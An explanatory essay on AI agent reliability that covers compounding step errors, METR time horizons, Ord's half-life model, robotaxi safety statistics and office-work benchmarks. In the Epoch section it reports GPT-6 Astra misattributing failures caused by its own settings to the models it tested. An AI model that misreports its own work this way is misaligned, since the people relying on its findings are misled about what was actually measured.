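Long tasks require high reliability at each step because an agent has many chances to fail. If a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, then the probability of success is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 90%.

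The same formula gives a more hopeful result for progress. The number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, that length doubles to about 138 steps, and at 99.9% it reaches about 693. A gain of half a percentage point might look trivial on a test of single steps, so progress can appear to be slowing on short tests while the length of task agents can complete is growing quickly.

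The formula applies only if every mistake ruins the task, but an agent can often fix its mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake at 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of them before they do any harm. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an unfixed mistake, and the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Teaching the agent to check its work this well would help as much as making it ten times less likely to make a mistake.

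The Princeton results suggest that agents repair some kinds of mistake better than others. Most coped well with tool failures, which usually produce an error message, but their poor discrimination suggests that they often miss mistakes that don't produce one. A programming agent can run its tests and fix whatever fails, but an agent that misreads a refund policy may carry on with full confidence. Some mistakes also can't be repaired, such as paying the wrong person or deleting a file that has no backup.

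### METR's time horizon

Counting steps is awkward in real work because people divide the same task into different numbers of steps. METR instead measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

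METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to each agent's results:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t,

where P is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers that METR estimates for each agent. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which P equals 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which P equals 0.8.

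An agent's time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. METR's people start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need less time.

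Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

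The problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding.

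The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Horizons also depend on the kind of work. Discussing the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave horizons for using a computer by sight that were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making real coffee at about two minutes.

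### A half-life for agents

A 50% chance of success is too low for most unsupervised work, so users need to know how much shorter the tasks must be for an agent to succeed 80% or 99% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task contains. Its probability of completing a task of length t is then

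S(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ is the failure rate, or "hazard rate". A radioactive atom's chance of surviving follows the same formula, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life.

To find the horizon for any probability p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t, which gives T(p) = −ln p / λ. Dividing one horizon by another removes λ:

T(80%) / T(50%) = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

T(99%) / T(50%) = ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.014.

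An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. Above 99%, each extra nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord's model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may fail at two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. The model would make sense if long tasks consist of many small ones and agents seldom recover from failing one.

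If the model is right, longer horizons should eventually bring high reliability. Going from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a fixed length requires about six doublings of the horizon. Ord estimated that this would take about four years if the horizon doubled every seven months. At METR's later rate of one doubling every 131 days, it would take a little over two years.

People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord noted that the difference could also come from combining the results of people with different abilities.

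### Whether the failure rate is constant

Ord found that his curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. It fits the results of later AI models less well. The table uses the horizons that METR first published for three AI models, as reported by Ord, tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The half-life model predicts a ratio of 0.32 for all three.

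| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, but the 80% horizon less than doubled. On these figures, the models became able to do much longer tasks but did not become dependable on tasks much longer than half an hour.

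The 80% figures are less reliable than they appear because METR takes them from a single curve fitted to all of an agent's results, rather than measuring them separately. If a new model succeeds on a few more very long tasks, the curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI. Difficulty barely increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 30-minute horizon should succeed on about 95% of two-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute ones, but if these tasks are almost equally difficult, the two success rates should be much closer. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon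 to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao quotes him as writing in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their failure rate falls as a task goes on. Other researchers had fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is less than 1, the rate falls as the task continues. The best recent models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a value of about 0.37.

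For a given 50% horizon, a falling failure rate makes very high reliability harder to reach, because more of the failures come early, including on short tasks. An agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes if κ were 1, five minutes if κ were 0.9, and only 31 seconds if κ were 0.6. Small differences in the shape of the curve, which are hard to measure, therefore have a large effect on how much unsupervised work an agent could do.

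Zhao argues that these curves cannot show how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Suppose the rate is constant within every task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 100 minutes. The overall success rate is then 50% at 26 minutes. A single half-life of 26 minutes would imply a success rate of 6% at 104 minutes, but the rate in this example is 24%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

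Repeated runs provide a better test. With a constant failure rate, succeeding four times at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task of the same kind:

(e^(−λt))⁴ = e^(−λ · 4t).

This remains true on average when tasks have different failure rates, as long as long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. In METR's data, according to another analysis that Zhao cites, it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this implies that the failure rate rises during a task, whereas the Weibull curves seemed to show that it falls.

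Even this result assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments with two openly available models, using tasks whose steps could be checked one by one. Zhao compared the models' accuracy on the same opening steps in a short task and in one twice as long. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task every time, and this seems to be mostly because the longer task came with longer lists for the model to consult.

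If agents doing real work have the same weakness, per-step accuracy measured in short tests will overstate how well they do on long tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right in a short test but only 98% in a long task would have a 13% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, not the 37% implied by the short test. But Zhao's tasks were artificial, and an agent that can write notes or split up a long job might avoid much of the loss.

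Calculating a 99% horizon from a 50% one is unreliable, and measuring it directly is difficult. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions or scoring, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

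## Rare events and the testing they require

For some jobs even 99% reliability is far too low. In 2013 the United States had about one road death for every 92 million miles driven. Whether a driverless car is fit to drive alone depends largely on how it handles situations it almost never meets, so it could make ordinary trips for years without showing whether it was as safe as a human driver.

### Individually rare, collectively common

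Engineers use the term "edge case" for an unusual situation that a system may handle badly. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by the car-safety researcher Phil Koopman, defines edge cases as things that are missing or too rare in a system's training data. Some are bizarre, such as a stop sign telling drivers to give way to fighter jets, which Koopman has seen at naval air stations. Others look ordinary to people. Koopman's team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothes, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or near construction sites.

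An edge case can also be a new combination of familiar things. If a pedestrian is leaning on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but may not include enough examples of each arrangement for the car's software to learn the difference.

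On a graph of situations in order of frequency, the rare ones form a long tail. Some invented numbers show why the tail matters. Suppose a car mishandles 100,000 kinds of situation and meets each kind once in 10 billion miles. It will then mishandle something every 100,000 miles, because

100,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 1/100,000.

After 10 million miles, a fleet of these cars has met about 100 such situations, nearly all of different kinds. If the engineers fix every one, 99,900 kinds remain and the failure rate falls by only 0.1%.

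Now suppose the car mishandles only 100 kinds of situation and meets each one, on average, once in 10 million miles. It still fails about once every 100,000 miles, but after 10 million miles the fleet has met about 63 of the 100 kinds, and fixing those removes about 63% of the failures. This fleet would improve much faster than the first, although both would have the same test results at the start.

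Engineers can roughly estimate the chance that the next problem will be new from the share of recorded problems that have come up only once. The statistician I. J. Good developed this method from an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of one-time problems would be close to 100% with 100,000 kinds of problem and about 37% with 100 kinds.

Like Cummings, Koopman doubts that developers can ever collect enough examples to cover every edge case. Retraining does not always work either. He cites a school district that tried and failed to help the robotaxi company Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He expects it will take at least a decade for robotaxis to handle enough edge cases by themselves, but this is a judgement, since nobody knows how many edge cases there are.

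### The rule of three

Suppose a machine completes n independent trials without a failure. If it fails each trial with probability p, its chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, a tester looks for the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

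p ≈ 3/n.

The statistical rule of three estimates the highest likely error rate when no errors have been observed. If a café's agent places 300 bread orders without a mistake, and future orders resemble those, the owner can be 95% confident that the agent gets no more than about 1% of orders wrong, which is acceptable for bread.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. They treated each mile as a trial and used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive

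3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. By the same method, one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed for less serious failures and for more precise conclusions. All the figures in the table assume 95% confidence.

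| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own failure rate to within 20%, if that rate equals people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than people's, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

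Precise measurement takes so many miles because it requires observing many failures. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. Small improvements are especially hard to detect. If driverless cars reduced deaths by 5% instead of 20%, showing the reduction would take 215 billion miles. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

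### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers of safety-critical software had faced this problem long before. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist, says such systems need a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation (Sifakis, 2026, *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*). By the rule of three, a tester would need 300 million hours without a failure to support that figure. That would take one machine 34,000 years, or a thousand machines 34 years, and any change to the software during that time would cast doubt on the earlier results.

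Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered whether backup programs could avoid the need for such long tests. Suppose two teams each write a program that fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the programs fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, and testers could support that figure by running each program for about 30,000 hours. But both programs may fail on the same difficult inputs. Checking that joint failures are so rare would take hundreds of millions of hours, so the long test would still be necessary. Butler and Finelli also rejected models that predict future reliability from how quickly failures decline as programmers fix bugs, because these models still need too much testing to support claims about very low failure rates.

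Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a different calculation. An observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the program will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For a 99% chance, it would need to have run for 99,000 hours without a failure. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

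These arguments concern what testers can show in advance, so a machine may still be more reliable than its tests demonstrate. Airliners are extremely safe, and Koopman attributes this to industry standards, independent checks and engineers who look for problems before a crash. Inspecting a program's design also provides evidence beyond how long it has run. Inspection is harder for a neural network because, as Sifakis points out, its behaviour does not come from explicit rules.

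### The forecasts for 2020

In 2012 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

Sifakis calls the predictions of full autonomy by 2020 "completely wrong", and they were wrong about cars that can drive anywhere a person can. Doyle's Catch helps explain the mistake, since the cars had performed well in demonstrations on familiar roads in good weather. A narrower prediction of driverless taxis in one suitable place by the end of 2020 would have been right, because Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area that October.

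Robotaxi services expanded slowly and unevenly. Waymo's rival Cruise had closed its robotaxi business by the end of 2024. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, and that a year later it was providing more than half a million rides a week.

Construction zones led Waymo to stop freeway service twice in one year. It paused freeway trips in May 2026, a day after suspending all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and cars that drove into floodwater (SFist, 2026). In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, said the cars could enter closed construction zones because they either missed the closure signs or prioritized avoiding other hazards (American Bazaar, 2026).

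Waymo changed its software and began a gradual return to freeways in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, California, and soon afterwards another tried to drive around police cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles declared Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. At the end of the month it issued two recalls that each appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one of the faults still had no remedy.

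### What Waymo's safety record covers

Waymo's cars have nevertheless been much safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Waymo publishes a comparison covering 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It estimates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance, adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

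| Type of crash | Change against human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | 841 |
| Serious injury or death | −95% | 55 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | −93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | −86% | 56 |

These differences are too large to be luck. The figure for serious crashes implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Although 3 is a small count, a 95% confidence interval would put the true reduction at 85% or more, taking the human figure as exact. Waymo has also driven well over the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock thought necessary to detect a 20% fall in injuries.

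Waymo has an interest in the result, but it bases its crash counts on legally required reports, publishes the data, and uses peer-reviewed methods. Insurance claims also support the result. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general and 90% fewer than among drivers of recent cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

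At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of their 275-million-mile threshold. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths and acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to detect a difference from human drivers.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has limited mileage, and the five areas get little or no snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to the cars' reliance on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo pools miles from many versions of the software because each version has too few on its own, but Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current cars.

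Finally, the comparison counts crashes, so it can miss dangerous behaviour that does not cause one. Waymo's November recall concerned eleven incidents in closed lanes, none of which led to a collision or an injury. Even if those cars had driven past workers on a street the comparison covers, its figures would not have changed. The low crash rate therefore does not contradict the regulator's alarm.

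### Tesla's robotaxis and remote staff

Tesla has much less evidence. It removed the safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026, and in July it said that the cars had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" covered every crash with an injury, the true rate could, by the rule of three, be as high as one such crash per 127,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about one per 265,000 miles, so Tesla's record could not rule out a rate twice that of human drivers.

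By the end of September, Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles with no one at the wheel or monitoring from inside. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analysis by a critic of the company, counts 24 incidents in Tesla's reports to NHTSA for those miles, including nine in August and at least one that put someone in hospital. The count alone does not support the title's claim, because robotaxi companies have to report even minor contact, whereas many small crashes between human drivers never reach the police.

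In five of the reported crashes, three of them since the monitors left, a Tesla employee was steering the car remotely. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the employee took over. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

Waymo's remote staff have a different role. A car can ask them for information about a confusing scene, but it continues to do the driving. Waymo says an independent audit found this consistent with industry practice for autonomous cars. Reimer disagrees with the label "autonomous" and calls the service "highly automated" because so many people work behind the scenes. The safety record reflects the cars and staff working together, so it does not show how the cars would perform without help.

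Koopman considers remote staff essential and has no objection to them if they can do the job safely. But a car must first detect that it needs help, and one that misses a closure sign, for example, has nothing to prompt a request. Detection is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The software agents in the Princeton reliability study had similar trouble recognising their own failures.

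Even when a car does call for help, the person who answers has to understand the scene, perhaps by checking whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. That can take tens of seconds, while traffic keeps moving. The person can also make a mistake that the car cannot detect, such as telling it that a red light is green.

### When every car has the same fault

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled and blocked traffic across the city, as Yoshida recounts in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* Waymo explained afterwards that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm. With so many lights out, the requests piled up. Remote help that worked on normal days failed when a large part of the fleet needed it at the same time.

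Human drivers also make mistakes in a power cut, but different drivers make different mistakes. Koopman told Yoshida that computer drivers "all react the same way", which produces what engineers call a common cause failure. Suppose each of 1,000 cars breaks down on one day in every 1,000. If the breakdowns are independent, the city has to clear about one car a day. If they all have the same cause, no cars break down for 999 days and then all 1,000 stop at once, perhaps blocking fire engines. The average is the same in both cases, so a failure rate per mile would not distinguish them.

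Shared faults also weaken the evidence from large fleets, because the rule of three requires independent trials. If a thousand cars drive through a power cut with the same software, the result is closer to one test than to a thousand. Waymo's 271 million miles are good evidence about how its cars handle red lights and cyclists, which they meet constantly in different circumstances. Those miles provide very little evidence about how the cars would handle a major earthquake, because driving on days without one doesn't test that.

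Identical software also lets a company send a correction to every car, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. But the company first has to find a correction that works, as the construction zones show.

### Simulation, restricted areas and human drivers

Developers can use simulation to create rare events instead of waiting for them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Such tests use rare events efficiently, but they can include only situations that someone has recorded or imagined. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation along with other methods and still expected some uncertainty to remain.

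Koopman proposes a full-scale emergency drill in San Francisco, like those that American airports must hold every three years. A drill can expose problems that nobody thought to put into a simulation, such as a wrong telephone number for a hospital. It would test remote staff, police and firefighters as well as the cars.

Another approach is to keep machines away from conditions they cannot handle. Waymo currently deals with closed freeway lanes by staying off freeways. This works well for hazards with a fixed location, but floods and power cuts can reach a car inside its permitted area. California has partly addressed this problem in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, which requires driverless cars to leave an area during an emergency and stay out until it ends. The requirement depends on cars being able to leave,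 which the stalled cars in San Francisco could not do.

Supporters of driverless cars also object to demanding perfection when human drivers kill so many people. Modelling in the RAND study *The Enemy of Good* found that introducing the cars sooner would save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier (2025) quotes a neurosurgeon who likens Waymo's results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment clearly works. He also quotes a critic who replies that regulators would halt a drug trial that had led to as many deaths as driverless cars have.

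The critic's comparison is weak because researchers judge a drug by whether patients who take it do better than those who don't, not by whether any die. A better objection is that pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, have not agreed to take part. But refusing to allow cars that prevent most serious injuries would also harm people who had no say in the decision.

RAND's case for introducing the cars early applies even to cars only slightly safer than human drivers, but its other study, by Kalra and Paddock, showed that slight improvements are the hardest to establish. A regulator could approve a car that seemed 5% safer and then need 215 billion miles of driving to find out whether it was. The case for early introduction is much more convincing for Waymo's cars on city streets, where the reduction in injuries is large enough to measure.

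Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in. California's approach in late 2026 is close to this. Waymo may carry passengers without a driver on surface streets, where it has driven hundreds of millions of miles. It has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it returns to the state's freeways.

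## Test scores and whole jobs

Driverless cars are tested on roads, among other traffic. Most of the published evidence on AI agents that do office work comes from benchmarks, and a benchmark task can differ from a job as much as a parking exercise differs from a commute. In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for tests of qualities such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly.

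A test can lack construct validity because it leaves out part of what its name covers, or because people can pass it without the ability it is meant to measure. A written test on the rules of the road would be a poor test of driving because it leaves out steering, and a candidate who has seen the questions beforehand can pass it from memory. The "language understanding" benchmarks that Mitchell criticised had both faults. Validity also depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. A coding benchmark may correctly rank how well models write code but not show whether a company could do without its programmers.

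### What a benchmark task leaves out

Benchmark designers need to give every model the same task, mark thousands of answers cheaply and justify each mark, so they tend to write tasks that contain all the necessary information, state exactly what to do and have an answer that a program can check. In a typical programming benchmark, a model receives some files and a description of a fault, and it succeeds if the corrected program passes a set of hidden tests.

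The benchmark covers only the middle part of a company programmer's work. Before writing a fix, she has to find out which of several faults matters most, perhaps by asking the people who deal with customers. She may notice that the request is based on a misunderstanding, and that fixing the fault as described would break something else. Once the tests pass, she still has to judge whether her colleagues will be able to follow the code in a year.

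*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives two more reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are in practice. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty to distinguish new models from older ones rather than models from people. Developers also sometimes train a model for a particular benchmark.

Tasks that are easy to mark are also easier to train models on, because learning by trial and error requires quick and accurate feedback. Newsroom America reports that this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, has driven progress in coding and mathematics. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore often the easiest for models to learn.

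### Epoch's tests on its own work

Hong and Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do the jobs of its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, which Epoch published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

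Epoch graded the results against lists of what it would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of items met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong and colleagues warn that a model scoring 65% is not necessarily 65% of the way to that point, because it may have met the easier items. They add that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

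Some of the mistakes were errors of judgement that a benchmark with a single correct answer could not have revealed. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output to so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, when its own settings had caused them. Nobody had asked it to check for this, but a competent researcher would have checked. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple one.

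Within a month, Hong (2026) reported a second round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again testing six models and marking their work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that asking them to check and revise their work would not have been enough.

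No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October results came out, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it had kept the task, the leading models would probably have passed at least one task.

Eleven tasks at one research group are also a small sample, and a single attempt without help is a hard test. A new employee can ask what a chart is for and may get several rounds of comments before anyone calls the chart a failure. Epoch's standard is right for deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a task, but too strict for deciding whether the agent is useful.

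Still, the test revealed a difference that ordinary benchmarks missed. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were 17 points apart on it, though they are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. If the index measured ability at Epoch's kind of work, the two models should have scored about the same on the test.

### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI built a much larger test of the same kind, the Remote Labor Index. It has 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in 23 fields including architecture, video editing, jewellery design and game development. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's version. HCAMag's *Your AI agent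 isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* gives the example of a window design, which no client will pay for if the dimensions are wrong, however attractive it looks.

*Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, introduced the index in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of the 240. The most common failure was poor-quality work, followed by incomplete work. By mid-2026 the best score was 4.17%, or 10 projects. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the index, told HCAMag that agents could complete parts of a project but seldom all of it reliably. Asked about the future, she said, "I wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump."

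The jump came within months. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, or 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. Sehwag's forecast was reasonable, since the score had barely moved in half a year. But the leading model in mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.6, was already several months old, so the ranking may have lagged the state of the art.

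The way the index counts success also hides progress until late. As with the steps of a long task, the chances multiply. If an agent meets each of a project's 20 requirements with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that it meets them all is

q²⁰.

| Share of requirements met | Share of projects accepted |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 1.9% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 96% | 44% |

The figures are invented, and real requirements are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a brief will fail many of them at once. But they show how a score can stay below 5% while agents improve steadily, and then climb steeply, and why Fable 5.2 could meet 82% of Epoch's items and still pass none of its tasks. Even under this formula, a jump like the one on the Remote Labor Index takes a real improvement. In this example, the share of requirements that the agent misses has to fall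 from 15% to 4% for acceptance to rise from about 4% to 44%.

The index has its own weaknesses. It compares agents' work with finished professional work, so it does not show how often a second freelancer would have matched the first. Evaluators sometimes preferred the agents' logos and other images to the human versions, perhaps more for their polish than for how well they met the client's needs. Freelance projects are also among the easier work to hand to a stranger, because the client has already written a brief and gathered the files, and someone inside the company will decide what to do with the result.

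### Professional assignments and simulated workdays

Agents' Last Exam, which a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in June 2026, covers a wider range of occupations. More than 250 professionals in 55 industries contributed 1,490 assignments that take people hours to weeks, such as preparing a legal filing, building a financial model or designing a part for a factory. An agent gets no credit for partly correct work. Yiyou Sun, one of its main authors, said the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people at almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027.

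According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, OpenAI's programming agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.5, did best at the launch, completing 26.2% of the assignments. On the hardest assignments, which require an agent to get many steps right over a long stretch of work, the systems averaged 2.6%. Codex completed 8.6% of these, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, completed none. One configuration cost $630 to run, processed 763 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), and succeeded 2.9% of the time.

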